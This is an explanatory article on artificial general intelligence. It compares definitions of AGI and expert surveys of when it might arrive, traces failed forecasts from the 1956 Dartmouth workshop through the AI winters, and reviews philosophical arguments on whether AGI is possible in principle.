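# Artificial General Intelligence as a Company Goal, and How Expert Views of Its Feasibility Changed

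## What AGI means, and three ways to doubt it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of job. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than almost anyone alive but could do nothing else. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI's full form, "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 article on military technology, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among their colleagues a few years later. AGI remained a fringe interest for a long time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, describes how human-level AGI went within about a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

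Expert forecasts also shifted toward earlier dates for AGI. People often combine this history with that of AGI as a company goal, and say that experts once thought AGI impossible and then changed their minds. This claim is hard to test because "AGI", "impossible" and "expert" each have several meanings.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter contains the best-known company definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or whether physical labour is included. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, infer that OpenAI did not have physical labour in mind, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional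 skill, have no clear price. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission without this definition. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes only that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

Surveys of AI researchers use stricter wording. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines its two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than paid workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Although the two targets look almost identical, respondents in 2023 put FAOL 69 years later than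 HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

HLMI also has an older meaning that is much easier to satisfy. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013, used it for machines that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a useful guide to the field from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply this older definition to the AI Impacts figures, which are for the "every task" version. They also say FAOL requires economic deployment, which the survey's own instruction rules out. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting and people then checked it, so it is worth tracing the report's numbers back to their sources.

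Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid. One side of it measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The other side measures breadth, which is either narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. It doesn't need a body, and it doesn't need to have been deployed. To be rated at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks or how many. They think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions, and they place OpenAI's threshold higher, at Virtuoso. Critics have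 objected to the two-value scale for breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

The most demanding definition limited to non-physical work comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which the system beats the top human performance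 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The published forecasts use the first definition.

### One imagined system

Suppose a company builds a system that writes software and most kinds of documents better than nine in ten professionals. The system has no body, and it can't retain what it learns from one day to the next unless someone writes it into its instructions.

| Definition | Met? | Deciding point |
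| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Arguable | Whether physical work counts, and how much of the remaining work is really coding and writing |
| HLMI | No | "Every task" includes wiring a house |
| FAOL | No | Surgeons and truck drivers have occupations too |
| Competent AGI | No | Generality includes learning new skills |
| LEAP | Probably not | Many desk jobs depend on knowledge built up over months |

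The system would probably count as Emerging AGI on the Google DeepMind grid, with Expert performance on some tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 to be similarly mixed, but at a lower level.

If the system also had a lasting memory and could learn on the job, it might pass as Competent AGI, and perhaps meet LEAP's definition if it were good enough across all desk work. It would still fail both AI Impacts targets because it could not do physical work. Memory and learning also matter for the working definition used by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR defines AGI as AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months, which a system without lasting memory would struggle to complete.

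Two people who define AGI differently can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI might arrive.

### Three doubts

Someone who thinks the companies will fail to build AGI may hold any of three views. The strongest is that AGI is impossible in principle, whatever the method, money or time. A more modest view is that AGI is possible but present methods will not produce it. This mostly means doubting large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. The mildest view is that AGI is possible but far off.

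Different evidence bears on each of these doubts. If the next few generations of language models barely improved, the case against present methods would be much stronger, but the case for impossibility in principle would hardly change, because the failure of one design is little evidence about all possible designs. Forecasters should then move their dates later, by an amount that depends on whether a better method was close. If models instead kept improving quickly, people with late dates should move them earlier, and critics who had said a particular task was out of reach should concede that task. A philosopher who holds that no computer can understand anything could accept all the new scores without changing that view.

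That philosopher may not be denying AGI. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and someone can reject that claim and still expect machines to do every job. Morris and colleagues don't require consciousness or human-like understanding for AGI, and neither do the other definitions above.

A sound argument that AGI is impossible in principle would also settle whether current methods can produce it and when it might arrive, but refuting such an argument would leave both questions open. Doubting current methods also doesn't require thinking AGI is far off, and someone who trusts them may still expect a long wait. One researcher might think language models are a dead end but expect a better idea within ten years, while another might think present methods will work, but only after computers have been getting cheaper for another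 fifty years. Some insiders also have doubts about method. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for a company trying to build AGI, think it may come within a decade or less, but also allow that the current approach may reach its limits by the end of this decade.

Some remarks are hard to sort. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". This is better read as an objection to the word "general" than as a claim that AGI is impossible in principle, though it sounds like the latter out of context. The paper argues that people are not fully general either, since there are things no human could learn, and on that view a machine could equal people without being "general". In the same passage, LeCun doubts that self-supervised learning (the technique behind language models) will be enough, which is a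 doubt about methods.

Survey answers can also blur the line between doubting that FAOL will come soon and thinking it impossible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 responses. The median respondent said it would take 70 years for FAOL to become as likely as not, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Some of them may have meant "never", but we can't tell that from a number of years. Other respondents gave the chance of FAOL within 50 years, and half of them answered 10% or less. Those answers show strong doubt about the date, but they don't amount to calling FAOL impossible.

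### How to read a timeline

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level. Forecasters usually summarize it with a median year, the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%. The 2023 AI Impacts forecast for HLMI, for example, had a median of 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that HLMI comes later or never. The same forecast included a 10% chance that it comes by 2027.

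A group forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 forecast is the year the average curve crosses 50%, which may not be the year a typical respondent would give. Adamczewski used the same survey but merged the HLMI and FAOL answers and took medians instead of averages, and his curve crosses 50% in 2073. Neither method is a mistake, but he advises against quoting a single year. He prefers to give two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, along with the spread of opinion, which is very wide. A quarter of experts gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

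Some forecasts hold only if something else happens first. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The panel's median year of 2050 applies only to the futures in which that happens. To get a rough overall chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, the panel's other two published points. The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date, though this is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions. The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chance that it arrives after 2100 or that a panel cannot agree on what it is looking at. Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question assumes that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

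Forecasts also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; businesses and the public start using it regularly; and it begins to change productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right. The gaps can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains followed the first use of electricity by two to four decades. They add that software spreads faster, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

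HLMI, FAOL and the Google DeepMind levels all concern what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. LEAP's definition also requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. OpenAI's wording is less clear, and Morris and colleagues argue that defining AGI by economic value implies that someone must deploy it before it counts. "Transformative AI", another common target, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Someone can expect AGI without expecting change on that scale. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

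### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Survey researchers have to choose another measure of expertise, and their choice affects the results.

AI Impacts selects people to survey by their recent publications. Its 2023 survey drew 2,778 participants from among authors at six leading AI venues. They know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues caution that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted responded, about one in five.

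Müller and Bostrom surveyed a different mix of people. Of their 170 respondents, only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it achievable, and probably fairly soon. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar pattern among people at three 2018 conferences. Every forecast showed a statistically significant difference between conferences, and those at the meeting on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it.

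LEAP recruits more broadly, from AI science, industry, economics and policy, and adds "superforecasters", people with strong records on other forecasting questions. The conditional median for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of the big AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have a lot of money at stake.

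## Early predictions and their failure, 1956–1995

Several founders of AI research expected human-level machines within a few decades. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which four researchers had proposed the year before. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that any feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal was for ten people to work for two months, which it said might bring "a significant advance" on at least one hard problem, such as getting machines to use language. It acknowledged that the computers of the time might be too limited for some of the brain's higher functions, but said the bigger obstacle was that programmers could not make full use of them.

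The proposal set no date for human-level AI, but predictions with dates soon followed. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics found beautiful. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts with this talk.

Herbert Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from his *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), though writers often date it to 1965. Because it covers "any work", the forecast is close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), without the requirement that machines also be cheaper. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage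 in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But that is a claim about economics, not about what machines can do. People can keep a job that machines are able to do if the machines are worth more elsewhere.

Marvin Minsky, who co-proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him a prediction that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said this, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take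 ten years.

Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth four, doubted the methods and the predicted dates but did not think the goal impossible. He accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But he thought that tasks like recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, and in 1963 he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser points out that most early AI papers contain no forecast, so optimists may be overrepresented in the record.

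### The General Problem Solver

Some of the confidence came from chess, because many early researchers believed that a program able to play it very well would have captured the core of human thought. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell could also cite working programs. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a standard work of mathematical logic, and in the late 1950s they and the programmer J. C. Shaw built the more ambitious General Problem Solver (GPS).

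GPS kept its method for solving problems separate from its information about any one subject. A user supplied a starting point, a goal, a set of permitted moves, and a table showing which moves reduce which kinds of difference. The program then worked as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look in the table for a move that reduces a difference of that kind.
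3. If the move fits the current state, make it and go back to step 1.
4. If it doesn't fit, set a subgoal of changing the state until it does, and run the whole procedure on that subgoal.
5. If nothing works, back up and try another move.

Suppose the program has to turn the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R". The left half has an "if" where the goal has an "or", so the program applies a rule of logic that turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". This gives "(P or Q) and R", and the program then swaps P and Q to reach the goal.

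Given different tables, the General Problem Solver (GPS) could also solve puzzles unrelated to logic. It was reasonable to hope that it would handle harder subjects once someone had written down the relevant facts. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, observed that several programs already rivalled people in restricted areas, and that GPS might remove some of the restrictions. John McCarthy, who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, later connected this hope to the failed forecasts. He wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that GPS's inventors had been wrong to believe that any problem-solving ability would fit its scheme, and that this belief had led to published predictions with dates attached.

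### Why small successes didn't scale

Programs like these search through sequences of moves, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with their length. If there are 10 possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences of five moves. A computer that checks a million sequences per second (a generous figure for the 1960s) can check them all in a tenth of a second. For fifteen moves there are 10¹⁵ sequences, which would take the same computer about 32 years.

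This is called the combinatorial explosion, and faster computers help little. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the fifteen-move search in under twelve days, but an eighteen-move search would still take 32 years.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves, such as GPS's table of differences. If a heuristic rules out seven of the ten moves at every step, the fifteen-move search shrinks to about 14 million sequences, which take 14 seconds to check. A thirty-move search, however, still takes six and a half years. The heuristic also has to avoid discarding the right move. McCarthy noted that chess programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play, rather than because they had misjudged a position.

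Good heuristics depend on knowledge of the subject. In logic, someone can list the ways two formulas differ and the rules that remove each difference. Nobody knew how to write such a list for understanding a newspaper article. The early demonstrations mostly used games, puzzles and blocks on a table, where the searches were short and the useful knowledge was small enough to write into a program.

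### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and the council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved of research on practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He criticized the work between these two areas, which he called "building robots" and which included programs for general problem-solving and language.

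Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He argued that programs succeeded only when people had put a lot of detailed knowledge into them. The best chess programs played like a good county club member, and he credited this mainly to the human experience built into their scoring of positions. Terry Winograd's admired program, which conversed in English about blocks on a table, needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation. A general-purpose program seemed to Lighthill "as remote as ever".

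Lighthill's harsh verdict was about methods and dates. He reported that those who had studied the work generally considered highly general learning systems unrealistic in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate beyond that. In 1972, some scientists were still telling him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that the research Lighthill condemned had its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy made a similar complaint in his review, and added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports this claim, since it describes trying every possible answer in order and calls this inefficient. Lighthill had also praised conventional engineering for landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy answered that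 those systems had radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, possibly with cows on it, would require AI.

McCarthy did concede that AI had been "only moderately successful," and he wanted the inventors of general schemes to express their hopes more cautiously. Lighthill was right that general-purpose programs were not close, but he also thought computer recognition of handwriting was out of reach, and it is now routine.

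James Lighthill's 1973 report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation, after a 1966 committee found that machines could not produce usable translations of general scientific text and saw no prospect that they soon would. The American military research agency DARPA also reduced its AI spending around 1973. Other AI research continued despite these cuts, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

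### Expert systems and the second collapse

The boom came from expert systems, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules collected from human specialists. They followed the lesson that detailed knowledge of a narrow subject works better than a general method. One expert system, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

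In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of these years was mainly about useful narrow products. The forecasts he examined included only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated growth in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Many experienced researchers were nervous about the boom. The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations might end in disaster.

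Much of what he feared happened within a few years. Large expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose machines became able to run the same software. DARPA cut its AI spending again. The Fifth Generation project wound down in the early 1990s. It had produced parallel computers and software for logical reasoning, but nothing close to the machines its planners had hoped would converse and translate.

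In the 1990s many researchers preferred to describe their work as machine learning, speech recognition or another specialty, and avoided human-level AI. Much of the discussion moved to a small group of futurists on internet mailing lists, until the goal returned under the name AGI. The researchers' silence is only weak evidence that they thought human-level AI was impossible. Muehlhauser attributes it to their memory of how badly the field's early forecasts had gone.

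### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the record of AI predictions as a whole. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. That is a small share of the total, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

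Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if they gave one, and the median expert's prediction if the source was a group. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgement to convert phrases like "within thirty years" to a date.

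The predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions put it within five years of the predictor's expected death.

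The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the "expert" column actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Some people, including Good and Moravec, therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures that sort the predictors by occupation:

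| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, and the clustering remains, though it is weaker and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, and adding some missing predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 entries, down from 95. People who volunteer public predictions seem to be a biased sample, since surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later.

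The resemblance between failed predictions and the full list of predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of failures contains too many short predictions. Suppose that in 1985 three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed, but it would have been too early to judge the third. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, pointed out that if the full list still looks the same as the failures, recent predictions must be shorter than old ones were. Its direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is more useful. The two groups had similar distributions, which is some reason to distrust the later predictions. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, though a 1972 poll of computer scientists was not.

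The predicted date for AI can keep receding even when the reasoning behind it is sensible. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always see a 50% chance of it arriving within about 23 years. That person could give the same answer in 1960 and 1990 without making a mistake, but would have to believe that thirty years of research had brought AI no closer.

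### What failed dates show

Old forecasts are generally hard to learn from because they were often too vague to be judged for accuracy, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* But Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were clear enough to count as failures, and their failure should reduce trust in the reasoning behind them. The General Problem Solver (GPS) is good evidence that a general search method with a modest amount of added knowledge isn't enough for human-level AI.

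The failed early predictions are only weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. Someone in 1960 might have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 1980, a 25% chance of arriving later, and a 25% chance of never arriving. When 1980 passed without it, the last two probabilities should each have risen to 50%. This person had good reason to become more pessimistic, but no new reason to think "never" was more likely than "later".

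Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the date Simon had predicted. Anyone who had taken the missed deadline as proof that computers couldn't beat the best human players was wrong. The early researchers who had expected general intelligence to come with great chess were also wrong.

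## Arguments that AGI is impossible in principle

The failed forecasts did not settle whether anyone could ever build AGI. A few philosophers and scientists have argued that it is impossible, however good computers become. To succeed, such an argument has to cover machines that nobody has designed yet and show that they could not do everything AGI requires. Few of the famous arguments do both. Showing only that a machine could not be conscious is not enough, because none of the main definitions of AGI requires consciousness.

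### The objections Turing answered

The mathematician Alan Turing collected the objections of his day to machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), five years before the Dartmouth proposal. He wanted philosophers and scientists to take intelligent computers seriously, and his friend Robin Gandy described the paper as propaganda.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a person and a machine without seeing them and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then replied to nine objections:

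| Objection | Turing's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking needs an immortal soul | God could give a soul to a machine, as to an elephant |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful | This calls for consolation, not refutation |
| Mathematical logic sets limits on every machine | Nobody has proved that people lack such limits |
| A machine would have no feelings or awareness | By that standard, we can't know that other people think |
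| No machine will ever be kind, fall in love, learn from experience, and so on | People are generalising from the limited machines they have seen |
| A machine can only do what we order it to do | Machines often surprise us, and they might learn |
| The nervous system is continuous, not digital | A digital machine can still give the right sort of answer |
| No set of rules covers everything people do | People may still obey laws of nature that do |
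| People may have telepathy | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

Ada Lovelace raised the sixth objection in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she knew about, and that later machines need not have the same limit. Turing also suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

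Turing's reply about rules matters for several later arguments. He accepted that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But he distinguished these rules, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are facts about the body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People could lack a complete set of rules and still be machines in the sense of obeying such laws.

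Turing found the telepathy objection quite strong, because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". That evidence has not held up.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection became the best-known attempt to prove that AGI is impossible. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

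The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). His argument has five steps:

1. Any machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
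5. This works against every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Step 3 requires the person to know that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, the person can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this too.

The problem is worse if the machine is supposed to be a copy of Lucas's own mind, because he has to know that his reasoning is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if Lucas were such a machine, he could not prove his. Lucas answered that human contradictions are like breakdowns in a machine, and that people drop a contradiction when they notice it. But a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. The logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his foundations for arithmetic in 1893, and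 did not learn that his axioms led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the history of ideas about computing, quotes his conclusion that mathematicians do not find truths by a "knowably sound" procedure. A sound procedure never gives a false result. Mathematicians could still follow a sound procedure that they could never recognise as sound, perhaps because it is too long to check, or a procedure that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose found both ideas implausible, but the second fits the fact that good mathematicians make mistakes.

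Penrose inferred that the brain relies on some physical process that no computer can calculate. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (2026) that Penrose allows thinking to be a kind of computation, though not one that a standard computer could perform. If Penrose were right, someone might still build a machine that used the same process as the brain. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments are still used against AGI. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), for example, cites both men.

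### Dreyfus and Fjelland on skill and context

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research while the General Problem Solver (GPS) was still raising hopes. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and developed its argument in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972):

1. AI programs work by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.
2. Skilled people mostly don't work this way. A good chess player notices the important part of the board without checking every piece.
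3. What matters depends on the context. If a programmer writes rules for recognising the context, those rules will need further rules about when to apply them, and so on.
4. People avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some things matter to them from the start.
5. So programs of this kind cannot match human intelligence.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, and expert systems later failed on cases that their rules didn't cover. But if his argument is meant to cover all computers, Turing's distinction between rules and laws answers it. A computer could simulate brain cells without containing any rule about chess or traffic lights. Dreyfus thought that simulating the brain's physics would take far too much computation, but that is a practical objection rather than one of principle.

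In 1972 Dreyfus allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like a human being's. When he reissued the book in 1992, many researchers had turned to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Dreyfus recognised that his argument against explicit rules did not apply to them, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

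The Norwegian scholar Ragnar Fjelland went further. Fjelland (2020) argued that AGI is impossible in principle, even with deep learning (the use of large neural networks) and huge amounts of data. The argument of *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* goes roughly as follows:

1. Much human knowledge is tacit, which means that people have it but cannot put it into words.
2. People acquire this knowledge by growing up in a culture and acting in the world.
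3. Computers do neither, because they are not in the world.
4. So computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence.

Fjelland also drew on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that data on two things occurring together do not show which one causes the other. To find out, it helps to change one and see what happens to the other.

The problem is in step 3, which describes the computers we have but gives no reason why a robot could not act, run experiments and spend years among people. Tacit knowledge is also less of a barrier than it was for GPS, since a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to put the knowledge into words. Nobody can write down exactly how they recognise a cat, but neural networks learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs.

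Turing had doubted that a learning machine would need a human-like body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education requires only some means of communication in both directions. Her case shows that general intelligence is possible without sight or hearing, but because Keller had a body and a sense of touch, it doesn't show that a mind could do without both.

### Searle's Chinese Room

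John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about understanding. He asked readers to imagine the following:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters.
2. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes out answers that are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese.
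4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Critics can reasonably respond that someone can carry out a process without knowing everything it achieves, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding.

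The outcome of that dispute doesn't affect whether AGI is possible as companies and surveys define it, because Searle grants in his second step that the program answers as well as a native speaker. He also believed that the brain is a machine that thinks, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

Turing had answered a similar argument from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of what it felt. Turing imagined questioning a sonnet-writing machine about its choice of words, the way an examiner tests whether a student understands a poem. He thought that if the machine's answers were good enough, Jefferson would not dismiss them as an easy trick.

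### The case that AGI is possible

The main positive argument starts from the human brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument but set it out clearly:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
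3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as needed, so it can simulate the brain.

The argument that AGI is possible also assumes that an accurate simulation of a brain could do what the brain does. Searle objected that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. His objection may matter for consciousness, but a simulated engineer could still produce a usable bridge design.

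People who believe in an immaterial soul reject the first premise, but Landgrebe and Smith accept it, since they are materialists. The brain depends on a body and surroundings, but these are physical too, and a simulated brain could have a robot body.

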